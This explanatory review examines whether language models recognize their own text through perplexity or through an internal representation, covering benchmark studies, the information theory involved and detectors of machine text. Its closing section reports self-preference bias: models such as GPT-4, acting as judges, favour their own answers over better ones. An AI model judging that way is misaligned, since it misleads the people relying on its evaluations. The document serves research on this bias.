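# How language models recognize their own text: likelihood or internal representation

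## The question and the ways it is tested

Self-generated-text recognition, or self-recognition for short, is a language model's ability to distinguish text it produced from text produced by a human or another model. Some models do this better than chance under some conditions. A model does not remember earlier conversations unless they are included in its input, so it has to identify its own writing from clues in the text or in how it responds to the text. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a collection of tests of models' cognitive capabilities, calls this task "amnesic authorship attribution."

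The standard example comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). A human and a model each write a one-sentence summary of a news article, such as a report about a suspected arson attack on two tourist buses in Belfast. In a new conversation, the model is given the article and both summaries and asked, "Can you tell me which summary you wrote?" It may answer only "1" or "2".

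Suppose a model consistently picks its own one-sentence summary across a thousand articles. On the likelihood account, it picks that summary because the words are more probable under its own predictions, as they were when it wrote them. On the representational account, training gave the model an internal feature that represents its own writing, or itself as an author, and the summary activates that feature. A third explanation, which accounts for much of the data, is that the model picks the longer or better summary, which happens to be its own.

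### What a model computes, and how researchers look inside

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It writes by drawing one token from this distribution, appending it to the text and repeating the step. It runs the same calculation when it reads someone else's text, so it also assigns a probability to each token in that text. The negative logarithm of a token's probability is called its surprise, and perplexity summarizes surprise over a whole text (low perplexity means predictable text). Researchers call text sampled from the model on-policy and text from any other source off-policy.

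Nearly all current models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer carries one long vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The final state of this vector determines the next-token prediction. Its values at each layer are the model's activations, and a direction in the space of these values can correspond to a recognizable property of the text, such as its language or tone.

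A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to continue text from a very large corpus. An instruct model is the same model after post-training, in which developers teach it to answer as an assistant. The difference matters here because a model would get experience with its own outputs during post-training.

Researchers train a probe, which is a simple classifier, on a model's activations to find out what information they contain. If a probe can separate self-written from human-written texts, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two, though the model may not use it. In steering, researchers add a multiple of a chosen vector *v* to the residual stream while the model runs, changing an activation *h* to *h* + α*v*, and observe how the output changes. Projecting out removes the part of each activation that lies along *v*, replacing *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*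 when *v* has length one. If a behavior disappears when *v* is projected out, the model depended on that direction to produce it.

### Two formats and their scoring

The Belfast example uses paired presentation, in which the model picks which of two texts it wrote. In individual presentation, the model receives one text and classifies it as its own or not.

Researchers who can see a model's output probabilities usually use them instead of relying only on the printed answer. In the paired format, Panickssery and colleagues took the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" and rescaled them to sum to one, which gives a confidence as well as a choice. They ran every pair in both orders and averaged the two confidences. This was necessary because changing the order reversed GPT-4's judgments in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection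 and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, also ran both orders, and counted how often the label of the self-written text got the higher probability.

Individual presentation has a different problem, because models differ enormously in how willing they are to claim any text as their own. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked five commercial models the yes-or-no question about short computer programs. GPT-5 never answered "yes" in 1,668 items, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast answered "yes" to between 58% and 97% of items, depending on the benchmark. Since two thirds of the programs came from other models, always answering "no" would have given an accuracy of 66.7%. Barkhordar and Thapa therefore reported balanced accuracy, the mean of the "yes" rate on a model's own texts and the "no" rate on others', so that always giving the same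 answer scores 50%. Ackerman and Panickssery instead tested whether the probability of "Yes" was higher after the model's own text than after the other author's. A model that always prints "no" can still do well on this measure if its "no" is slightly less confident for its own texts. The two measures can therefore give different results for the same model, which probably explains some of the conflict in the literature.

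Studies also differ in where they put the candidate text. Most quote it in the user's message. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, also placed it in the assistant's own turn, as if the model had just said it. In a related set-up, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, wrote the start of the model's answer, known as a prefill, and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that.

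### Cues that imitate recognition

Chat models have easily spotted habits, such as opening with phrases like "Here are some highlights from the article" and often using bullet points. Panickssery and colleagues removed both, and matched punctuation and initial capitals to the human summaries. They did not equalize length, and Ackerman and Panickssery later found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote longer texts than the humans in three of four datasets and was using the difference to recognize its own writing. When they trimmed all texts to the same number of characters, the model lost most or all of its ability to tell its writing from that of other chat models, but it could still tell its writing from that of humans.

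The code experiments of Barkhordar and Thapa show how well length alone can predict a model's accuracy at recognizing its own programs. Across 14 pairings of evaluator and opponent, paired accuracy correlated at *r* = 0.93 with how often the evaluator's own program was the longer one. GPT-5 identified its own code against Grok's 82% of the time, but always choosing the longer program would have scored 97.5% on those pairs. DeepSeek-V3, which writes short programs, scored 30.5% against GPT-5 because it kept mistaking GPT-5's programs for its own. Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments, documentation and type annotations and gave the local variables neutral names. GPT-5's score against Grok fell to 45%. A small classifier trained on the same stripped programs still told the two models' code apart 94% of the time, so the code still contained identifying features that GPT-5 wasn't using.

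Quality works in much the same way. St. Amand and colleagues asked models which of two texts they had written and, separately, which was better. The more often a model claimed its own text, the more often it preferred that text, with *R*² between 0.61 and 0.89 depending on the type of task.

Using such a cue is not always clearly an error, though. If a model has learned that it tends to be wordy, then picking the wordier text is a crude form of self-knowledge, as Panickssery and colleagues point out about verbosity. The controls can show whether the model still recognizes its own text once the crude cues are gone.

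### The behavioral record

Panickssery and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets. When shown pairs of summaries, all three models scored above 50% at picking out their own. GPT-4 scored 73.5% against a mixture of summaries by humans and the other two models, while Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by humans. When shown one summary at a time, only GPT-4 had any real ability to recognize its own, and it very rarely identified a summary as its own. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored above 90%.

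Two other studies from 2024 reached conflicting results. In the Situational Awareness Dataset, Laine and colleagues had models continue the opening of a human text, and later asked them to distinguish their own continuation from the real one. Several larger models did better than chance. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson and colleagues had ten models write security questions and then pick out their own answer among several, and found no consistent self-recognition. The models tended to choose the answer they judged best, regardless of its source.

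Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, then tested ten larger models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, from 20 prompts for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then answered two questions about every text: "Did you write this?" and "Which of these ten models wrote this?" On the first question, mean accuracy was 82.1% for the short texts and 72.3% for the long ones, while always answering "no" would have scored 90%. On the second, it was between 10% and 11%, and chance was 10%. GPT and Claude models received 94.0% of the guesses for the short texts and 97.7% for the long ones, though they had written only 40% of the texts. Telling the models beforehand which ten models were the candidates barely helped.

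A model can recognize its own text fairly well and still fall short of the 90% benchmark. For example, a model that said "yes" to 90% of its own texts and 20% of all others would score only 81%. The F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) are stronger evidence of failure, because no model reached 30%, while the model in this example would get nearly 50%. Together with the results on the second question, they make a good case that these models mostly could not recognize their own writing when asked directly about a single text.

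Two behavioral studies from 2026 help to reconcile these findings. St. Amand and colleagues tested 21 models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Paired tests gave higher and more varied scores than individual ones. Evaluators did very well against weaker models and fell below chance against stronger ones, as expected if they were claiming the better text as their own. To control for text quality, St. Amand and colleagues estimated each evaluator's accuracy against an opponent with the same Arena rating, a score derived from human votes on answer quality. The average was about 60% in the paired format and 54% in the individual format, with the candidate text in the user's message. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 72% and 62%. Some above-chance accuracy seems to remain after this control, at least in the better models, but they did not control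 for length, so it may not all be recognition. Barkhordar and Thapa found a weaker effect for code, with balanced accuracy between 49% and 58% in the individual format, though four of their five evaluators were small, fast or older models.

The most recent models do better on a related task, identifying which lab's model wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models write stories, news articles and op-eds, then asked frontier models to name the lab behind each text without a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On texts from the other eight labs, no model did better than 35%, and most texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 were mistaken for Claude's. The models were asked who wrote each text, not whether they had written it themselves, and naming a lab is easier than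 naming a model. Even so, the 98% result is well above the near-chance guessing that Bai and colleagues saw a year earlier. It also suggests that a model could recognize its own text without a special sense of self, because a model that knows it is Claude and knows what Claude's prose is like could work out the answer. That would count as a version of the representational account, in which the model represents its own writing as one author's style among many, labeled with its own name.

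### What each account predicts

Paired accuracy alone is not enough to tell which account is correct, because a model's own text is usually both more predictable to it and closer to its style. An experimenter has to change predictability without changing style, or the reverse, to separate the two.

Memorized text helps separate the likelihood and representational accounts because a model can find it highly predictable even when it reads nothing like an assistant's prose. If predictability were all that mattered, a model should claim the Declaration of Independence as its own. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that a model gave its own one-sentence summaries an 85 to 88% probability of being its work, and famous memorized passages a probability near zero. This counts against the simplest likelihood account, but not against versions in which information about who wrote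 a text can override its predictability. A cleaner test would change the probability of anonymous text without changing its style. Claims of authorship should then change with the probability under the likelihood account, but not under the representational account.

Another way to test the question is to hide the prompt. A summary's probability depends heavily on the article and the instruction to summarize it. Removing both should take away much of the likelihood advantage of the model's own text but leave its style unchanged. Recognition should therefore fall sharply if it relies on likelihood, and only a little if it relies on a feature for style. Panickssery and colleagues, and Ackerman and Panickssery, kept the article in view in their tests, so the likelihood signal was still available to the model.

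Under both accounts, a model should have trouble telling its own text from that of a close relative trained on similar data in a similar way, so a failure to tell two chat models apart is weak evidence for either account. Comparing the model with its own base version is more useful. Text sampled from a base model is probable under that model, so if likelihood were enough, the base model should recognize its own writing as well as the instruct model recognizes its own. If recognition needs a feature that forms in post-training, the base model should fail. The comparison has to allow for base models being bad at answering questions of any kind.

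Removing a direction from the residual stream is the most direct test of the representational account. If a feature for "my writing" exists and the model relies on it, projecting it out should reduce correct claims of authorship and leave the model's ordinary next-token predictions largely intact. Under a pure likelihood account, no such feature exists. But a model may also represent its own surprise at a text as a direction in the residual stream, so an experimenter who finds a vector that controls claims of authorship still has to determine whether it represents authorship or how expected the text was.

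## Why a model's own text is likely under that model, and when it is not

A model writes by sampling from its own predictions, so most of the tokens in its text are ones to which it assigned high probability. It assigns them the same probabilities when it reads the text back in the same context. Whether this helps it tell its own text from another author's depends on how predictable the other text is to the model, and some authors' text is more predictable to it than its own.

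### Surprise, perplexity and entropy

Let *p*(*v* | context) be the probability that a model gives to token *v* after reading the prompt and all earlier tokens. The surprise of the token that actually comes next, *x*ₜ, is

*s*ₜ = −log *p*(*x*ₜ | context).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token with probability 0.9 has a surprise of 0.105 nats, and one with probability 0.1 has a surprise of 2.303. The perplexity of a text of *N* tokens is the exponential of its average surprise:

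perplexity = exp((*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *N*), with *n* = *N*.

A perplexity of 4 means that the text was as surprising, on average, as if every token had had a probability of one quarter.

Output entropy measures the prediction itself, before the next token arrives:

*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*v* | context) log *p*(*v* | context), summed over all tokens *v*.

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token, and it grows as the probability spreads out. It equals the average surprisal (negative log probability) of a token sampled from that distribution.

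### Own text against another author's

Suppose first that the model writes the text. Token *v* then turns up with frequency *p*(*v*) and costs −log *p*(*v*) each time, so the average surprise per token is *H*(*p*). Now suppose that another author, with token probabilities *q*, writes the text and the model reads it. The cost of each token is the same as before, but the frequencies are now *q*(*v*):

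−Σ *q*(*v*) log *p*(*v*) = *H*(*q*) + KL(*q*‖*p*), where KL(*q*‖*p*) = Σ *q*(*v*) log(*q*(*v*)/*p*(*v*)).

*H*(*q*) is the other author's entropy. KL(*q*‖*p*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra average surprisal from predicting that author's text with *p* instead of *q*, and it is never negative. Another author's text can still have lower average surprisal under the model than the model's own text, which averages *H*(*p*), because *H*(*q*) + KL(*q*‖*p*) can be smaller than *H*(*p*).

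A language with only two tokens is enough to show this. Let the model's distribution be *p* = (0.9, 0.1) at every step.

| Author of the text | *H*(*q*) | KL(*q*‖*p*) | Average surprise under *p* | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 | 1.38 |
| A varied author, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.511 | 1.204 | 3.33 |
| A monotonous author, (1, 0) | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 1.11 |

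Attributing the less surprising text to the model works well when the other text is by the varied author. It fails with the monotonous author, who always uses the model's most likely token, while the model itself uses that token only nine times in ten. Low perplexity shows that a text is predictable to the model, and another author's text can be more predictable than the model's own.

In a language model the distribution changes at every step, but the result still holds. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that the average surprise of a long text sampled from a model approaches the average entropy of the model's output distributions along that text. In long samples from GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the two averages stayed within two standard deviations of each other. For a *Harper's Magazine* article and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro, the average surprise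 under Llama 3.1 8B was several standard deviations above the average entropy.

Mudireddy and colleagues also found real cases of the monotonous author. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were several standard deviations less surprising than the entropy, evidently because Llama had memorized them. Llama would almost never produce such a passage by sampling. Even if it gave each correct token a probability of 99%, it would stray from the original after about 100 tokens on average.

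### Better tests of authorship

When there are two candidate authors and both distributions are known, the best statistic is the likelihood ratio *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test misses fewer of the model's own texts at the same rate of false claims. For example, a text that consists of the first token fifty times in a row has a perplexity of 1.11, so a perplexity test would attribute it to the model. But the model would produce this text with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and the monotonous author would produce it with certainty, so the ratio favors that author by nearly 200 to 1.

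The ratio also shows how much text a test needs. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) gives the error of the best test on *n* tokens as roughly exp(−*n* KL), where KL is the divergence between human writing and the model. If that divergence were 0.05 nats per token, the error would be about 29% for a 25-token summary and under 1% for 100 tokens. The divergence shrinks as a model imitates human writing more closely, so the test needs more text.

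A language model has *p*, its own distribution over text, by construction, but it also needs *q*, the distribution of text written by humans or other models. It would have to represent *q* separately from its own predictions. An explanation that relies on this ability would already be close to the representational account.

*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) describes a test that uses only *p*. The test compares a text's average surprise with the model's average entropy over the same text, and attributes the text to the model only if the two are close. In the two-token example, the difference is 0 for the model's own text, +0.879 for the varied author and −0.220 for the monotonous one, so the test can reject both authors' texts. It also rejects memorized passages, because they are too predictable.

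Radvand and colleagues prove that this test's errors fall exponentially with text length, but the guarantee against false claims holds only for authors whose text has a different average surprise under the model than the model's own text. For example, if the model's distribution is *p* = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), text from an author with *q* = (0.8, 0.2, 0) averages 0.639 nats per token under *p*, exactly as the model's own text does. A likelihood ratio would rule this author out the first time the third token appeared. A model using only its own predictions could therefore do considerably better than raw perplexity, but it would still mistake some other authors' text for its own.

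### Temperature, length and the missing prompt

Developers and users rarely sample from *p* exactly. Most often they change the temperature, which raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. *T* = 1 leaves *p* unchanged. In the two-token example, *T* = 0.5 turns (0.9, 0.1) into about (0.988, 0.012), and the text then averages 0.132 nats under the original *p*. *T* = 2 gives (0.75, 0.25) and 0.655 nats. At any temperature other than 1, the model's own text comes, strictly speaking, from a different distribution than the one used to score it. Compared with text sampled exactly from *p*, it looks more typical of the model at lower temperatures and less typical at higher ones.

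Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) measured how sampling settings affect perplexity in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*. They used Llama-3.2-3B, a base model, to generate counterparts to 2,000 human texts from eleven domains, using the same prompts under 37 sampling settings. The average perplexity of the model's texts was 2.64 at *T* = 0.5, 4.10 at 0.7, 11.07 at 0.9 and 38.08 at 1.0, compared with 14.32 for the human texts. At *T* = 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, its own texts were therefore less predictable under the model, on average, than the human texts.

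These averages are not very reliable, because they vary sharply between neighboring settings, which suggests that a few very strange texts dominate some of them, and because the saved texts did not include their prompts. The reversal is still understandable. Pretraining pushes *p* towards human writing, so for a base model the two averages should be close, and a few unlucky draws can decide which is higher. Other ways of broadening the sampling have a similar effect. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) found that letting the model draw from more of its less likely tokens also made machine text harder to tell from human text.

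The average surprise per token is more reliable over a longer text. In the two-token example, the surprise of a single token of the model's own text has a standard deviation of 0.66 nats. The standard deviation of the average is 0.13 nats over 25 tokens and 0.03 over 400. But a longer text doesn't correct a bad rule. If the model compares its own text with the monotonous author's and identifies the one with lower perplexity as its own, it is wrong 88% of the time with 20 tokens and more than 99% of the time with 50.

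If models used anything like a sound likelihood test, they should recognize longer texts more accurately. But the ten models in *Know Thyself?* were less accurate on 500-word texts than on 100-word ones. This is only weak evidence against the likelihood account, because their accuracy depended heavily on how often they answered "yes".

The prompt often matters more than either. Without it, the total surprise of a text *x* rises by log(*p*(*x* | prompt)/*p*(*x*)), the amount by which the prompt had made the text more predictable. This amount varies widely between texts. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues call this "the capybara problem" in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024). They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The answer is unsurprising given the request, but the language model Falcon, which scored it without the request, gave it a perplexity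 well above the average for both human and machine text. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder found that removing the prompt can eliminate the signal entirely for summaries by Llama models.

Recognition tests change the context of a summary even when they include the source article. The model wrote its summary in its own turn, directly after the request. In the test, the summary usually appears inside a user's message, so the model is predicting what a user would paste. In a paired test, the second summary also follows the first, and because both cover the same article, the first makes the second more predictable. This may be one reason why swapping the two texts changes so many answers.

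### What the model has available while it reads

An experimenter can calculate the perplexity of a text under an open-weight model in a few lines of code. The program runs the model over the text, looks up the probability of each token that occurred, and averages the logarithms. The model has no such program, and at each new position it receives only the token, with no record of how probable that token was.

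To compute how unlikely a token was under its own prediction, a model would have to compare the token with the prediction made at the previous position. Attention carries information from earlier positions in a transformer to later ones, but each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. The final distribution is computed after the last layer, so it isn't available to any later position. However, a middle layer may hold an early version of the prediction, and a higher layer at the next position could compare that version with the actual token.

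Averaging would be the easier part, because attention already takes weighted averages over earlier positions. The model would also need an expected value to compare the average with, and a learned link between the result and the answer "yes, I wrote this". Ordinary next-token prediction does not obviously require all of this. The likelihood account therefore requires both that a model's text is probable under its own predictions and that the model represents this probability in a form it can use. Some models do represent surprise internally.

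### How detectors repair raw perplexity

Researchers who build detectors of machine-written text found the weakness of perplexity early. They usually score a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen machine text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. Chance is 0.5, and a score near 0 means the detector almost always ranks the two in the wrong order.

In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared each text with slightly altered copies of itself. They masked two-word spans until 15% of the words were covered, had another model fill the gaps, and measured how much the log probability fell on average over 100 copies. A model's own samples tend to lose more probability than human texts when they are slightly rewritten. Since the copies have the same topic as the original, the topic's predictability largely cancels out. On news articles,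 this method's AUROC averaged 0.97 over five models, compared with 0.83 for raw log probability.

Binoculars, a detector by Hans and colleagues, uses two related models. Its score is the text's average surprise under the first model, divided by the average surprise, also under the first model, of the second model's predictions at the same positions. The denominator estimates how surprising a machine's choices would be in that context, so a strange topic raises both the numerator and the denominator. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well below 0.901, the cutoff under which text is classified as machine-written.

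Binoculars still depends on how the text was sampled. When Dubois and colleagues ran it on their Llama texts, its AUROC was 0.99 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.02 at 1.1. A classifier they trained on texts from all the sampling settings was at least 95% accurate on each one, so the texts must have contained clues that remained when the temperature changed. Some of these clues may have been in the human texts, because accuracy fell to an average of 72% when the human texts were news articles from a different source.

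A more recent detector drops the probability of the text altogether. Nassif and Cooper, in *Telescope*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, let a model read each token and then take the probability that the same token comes again immediately. Their score, Telescope Perplexity, is

−(1/*L*) Σ log *M*(*sᵢ* | *s*₁ … *sᵢ*),

where *M* is the model and *L* the number of tokens. Ordinary perplexity would leave *sᵢ* out of the context. Machine text scores higher, which means that the model finds repetition less likely after machine text than after human text. Nassif and Cooper suggest that models pick up simple habits about repetition early in training and never unlearn them. In line with this, the score rose sharply over the early training checkpoints of the model Pythia-2.8B and then leveled off, but this doesn't establish the cause.

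The most informative experiment cut the context to a single token. On a dataset of human and ChatGPT answers, with the small model SmolLM-360M as the reader, Telescope's AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.897, and ordinary perplexity's fell from 0.991 to 0.761. With only *sᵢ* in the context, Telescope's score for a token depends on that token alone, so the 0.897 seems to come entirely from which words the text uses and how often. That is closer to a measure of style than of how well the model predicted the text. Averaged over twelve reading models, however, Telescope beat ordinary perplexity on only eight of fifteen datasets and lost on the other seven.

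In principle, a model could use this signal more easily than surprise, because the token and the prediction that it will repeat belong to the same position. Nassif and Cooper tested it only as an outside detector. The signal also wouldn't be specific to a model's own text, since their detector used SmolLM-360M to identify text by ChatGPT. A model that relied on such a signal would distinguish its writing from a human's but confuse it with that of other chat models. Ackerman and Panickssery found this pattern in Llama-3-8B-Instruct after equalizing the lengths of the texts. A feature for assistant-like prose would produce the same pattern.

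## Whether authorship answers follow perplexity

If a model recognizes its own writing by how predictable the text is, its answers about authorship should change with the text's perplexity. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model from Meta, and found almost no relation between the two. This is the most direct behavioral evidence against the likelihood account, though it does not rule out every version. The best evidence for the account comes from models that judge how good a text is rather than who wrote it.

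### Accuracy on four datasets

The experiments used four datasets of human texts. The CNN dataset summarizes each article in three or four short highlights, and XSum summarizes each BBC article in a single sentence. Dolly has summaries of Wikipedia articles and answers that extract information from them. The fourth dataset, which Ackerman and Panickssery took from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), has continuations of texts such as Reddit posts and the EU AI Act. Llama wrote its own version of each text from nearly the same instructions as the humans had. The experiments used 1,000 texts from each dataset, except for Dolly, which had 1,188.

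In the paired format, Llama distinguished its own text from a human's with above-chance accuracy in all four datasets. Length accounted for part of this, since Llama's texts were typically 1.5 times as long as the human ones for CNN and XSum, and 1.4 times as long for SAD. Trimming all texts to equal length lowered that accuracy in most cases but raised it for Dolly, presumably because the human answers there were longer and length had been misleading the model. Keeping only texts that were already the same length gave similar results.

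After the texts were trimmed, the model had little or no accuracy left in telling its own writing from that of Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. It could still tell its own texts from its base model's, but some of the base model's texts were degenerate. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that chat models write in a similar style because their post-training is similar.

In the individual format, the model was reliably above chance on three of the four datasets, with accuracies between 57% and 66%. On Dolly it scored 52.3%, which is consistent with guessing. The base model was at chance on all four.

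### The perplexity test

For each pair of texts, Ackerman and Panickssery used Llama's predictions to calculate the perplexity of both texts, then divided the perplexity of Llama's own text by that of the other. A ratio below 1 means Llama's own text was more predictable to it. They also divided the probability Llama assigned to having written its own text by the probability it assigned to having written the other. For example, if Llama's text has a perplexity of 6 and the other text has a perplexity of 12, the first ratio is 0.5. If Llama assigns 80% to its own text and 20% to the other, the second ratio is 4. They then calculated the correlation between the two ratios over all pairs. If Llama relied on perplexity, the second ratio would tend to be higher when the first was lower, so the correlation should be negative.

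The table gives the results for comparisons with human text. The last two columns show accuracy in the individual format, with and without the source text and the writing instructions.

| Dataset | Median perplexity ratio, own to human | Pairs in which own text had lower perplexity | Correlation with answers | Accuracy with context | Accuracy without context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.53 | 80% | 0.04 | 57.2% | 53.2% |
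| XSum | 0.91 | 54% | −0.01 | 61.0% | 40.6% |
| Dolly | 0.74 | 64% | 0.06 | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| SAD | 0.11 | 99% | −0.04 | 65.8% | 65.6% |

Perplexity would have been a very good cue in SAD, where the human continuation typically had about nine times the perplexity of the model's own (median ratio 0.11). But the correlation between perplexity and the model's answers was only −0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.00. Across 18 comparisons with humans and other models, no correlation exceeded 0.16, and 16 were positive, the opposite of what using this cue would produce. Perplexity did not correlate with the model's answers in the individual format either.

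The two largest correlations, 0.16 and 0.14, came from comparisons with the base model. This may be because degenerate text is often repetitive and therefore predictable, and is unlikely to have come from a chat model.

Ackerman and Panickssery ran the same kind of analysis on length, using the untrimmed texts, and found clear effects in several comparisons, so a correlation near zero doesn't necessarily mean that the model's answers are too noisy to show any effect. The correlation between relative length and the model's answers was 0.21 for XSum summaries against humans, 0.31 against Claude 2, and as high as 0.63 in one of the Dolly comparisons. It was only 0.10 and 0.03 in the CNN and SAD comparisons with humans, so the method doesn't always detect a cue.

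The percentages in the table are further evidence, in some ways better than the correlations. Accuracy in the individual format also comes from comparing the two texts of a pair, so it is roughly comparable with the share of pairs in which the model's text had lower perplexity. If the model had always given the more predictable text the higher probability of "Yes", it would have scored 99% in SAD instead of 65.8%, and 80% in CNN instead of 57.2%. In XSum it would have scored 54%, but it did better than that, so it must have been using something other than predictability there.

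The comparisons with other chat models also count against the likelihood account. Llama's summaries had lower perplexity than Claude 2's in 88% of CNN pairs and 71% of XSum pairs. A model that could use perplexity should therefore have had little trouble telling its own summaries from Claude 2's, but Llama lost most or all of its ability to do so once the summaries were equal in length.

### Which likelihood signals could survive

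The correlation test assumes that the model's confidence rises steadily with its perplexity advantage. If the model instead follows a threshold rule and picks whichever text has the lower perplexity, it would pick its own text in nearly every SAD pair, however large the advantage. Its answers would then vary too little to show a correlation. The SAD correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and the gap between 99% and 65.8% is stronger evidence.

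In XSum, the same rule would have produced an obvious correlation. The human's sentence was more predictable in nearly half of the pairs, so the model's choice would have switched with the perplexity ratio. The measured correlation of −0.01 makes it very unlikely that the model followed this rule. However, raw ratios are lopsided. The ratio is 0.1 if a text's perplexity is a tenth of the other's and 10 if it is ten times the other's, so a few extreme pairs can dominate the correlation. Taking logarithms would avoid this.

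A model could also apply a threshold to each text separately, for example by rejecting only very surprising text. In many pairs, both summaries would then pass, and the model's preference between them would depend on other things. This fits the weak results for summaries. It fits SAD less well, because the human continuations there were so much more surprising that even a crude threshold should have rejected most of them.

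A model might also disclaim a text because of one or two words it would almost never have chosen, and this is harder to rule out. A token with a probability of one in a million has a surprise of 13.8 nats. In a text of 100 tokens, it adds at most 0.14 nats to the average and raises the perplexity by at most about 15%. Ordinary differences in topic could easily hide a change of this size, so answers that depended on such tokens might show no visible relation to the perplexity of the whole text. Testing this would require correlating the answers with the most surprising tokens in each text, or with the number of tokens above some level of surprise.

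The result also depends on the context in which perplexity is calculated. The same text can have different perplexities after the original request, inside a recognition test, and when the model has been told to play a character. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* describes a context-dependent signal that does follow authorship answers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, such as a librarian and a dragon. Then, without a character, it judged whether it had written each summary. The paper compares the model's average output entropy over a summary's tokens when it read the summary as the ordinary assistant and when it read it as the character who wrote it. The larger the gap between these averages, the less often the assistant claimed to have written the character's summaries (*r* = −0.81).

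This relation is much stronger than any in the smaller Llama's perplexity test, but the two are hard to compare. Each of the 22 data points is an average over 30 summaries, which removes most of the noise in individual answers, and the paper measured entropy rather than how surprising the actual words were. The characters also differ from the assistant in style as much as in predictability. A pirate's summary is full of words that an assistant wouldn't use, so the model could reject it either for being surprising or for sounding like a pirate. The distance between the activations for the character and for the assistant predicted the answers slightly better than the entropy gap did (*r* = −0.88). This evidence shows that a suitably conditioned likelihood signal is available and correlates with authorship claims, but not that the model uses it.

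### Removing the article and the instructions

In a further test, Ackerman and Panickssery showed the model only the text, which should hurt recognition much more if the model relies on likelihood than if it relies on style. They used the individual format and added a fifth dataset, of answers to questions from Quora.

Accuracy depended mainly on text length. For the summaries, which were under 100 tokens, it was at chance for CNN and Dolly and below chance for XSum, at 40.6%. For the texts of about 400 tokens, it was well above chance, at 65.6% for SAD and 62.3% for the Quora answers. Removing the context made almost no difference for SAD, where accuracy with the context was 65.8%. The CNN and Dolly results are not very informative, because accuracy was already low with the context.

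The likelihood account can explain the fall in XSum accuracy from 61.0% to 40.6%. The model's sentence had only slightly lower perplexity than the human's even in the original test, and removing the article could have reversed the difference. Similarly, Ardoin and colleagues found that, without the prompt, human news summaries mostly had lower perplexity under Ministral-3-8B-Instruct than the model's own summaries. The likelihood account can also explain why accuracy held up for long texts. By the hundredth token, the text itself provides much of the context that the prompt would have given, and perplexity is averaged over many more tokens.

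The representational account explains the results on long texts at least as well, since a feature for style should not need the prompt. It can also explain chance performance on short summaries. A sentence of 20 to 30 words, written to strict instructions, leaves little room for style, and without the article a model can't tell whether it would have picked the same facts. A score below chance is harder for this account to explain, because the BBC's human-written sentences would have to resemble Llama's own style more than Llama's sentences did. This is possible, since BBC summaries are smooth and formulaic. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the model initially misjudges these sentences and corrects itself when it has the context.

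The p-value for the XSum result suggests that it rests on only about 200 trials, so it needs repeating. Calculating the perplexity of the same sentences without the article would be more useful. If the model's wrong answers fell mainly on pairs where the human sentence was more predictable, this would be good evidence for the likelihood account in the one case where the original test found a correlation of almost exactly zero.

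### Judges prefer predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied how perplexity affects models that judge the quality of text. Such models often rate their own answers too highly, a bias called self-preference. Eight models judged pairs of answers from 33,000 conversations on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote on them. GPT-4 was the most biased. It made the same choice as the human voters in 94.5% of cases when they had preferred its own answer, but in only 42.5% when they had preferred the other model's.

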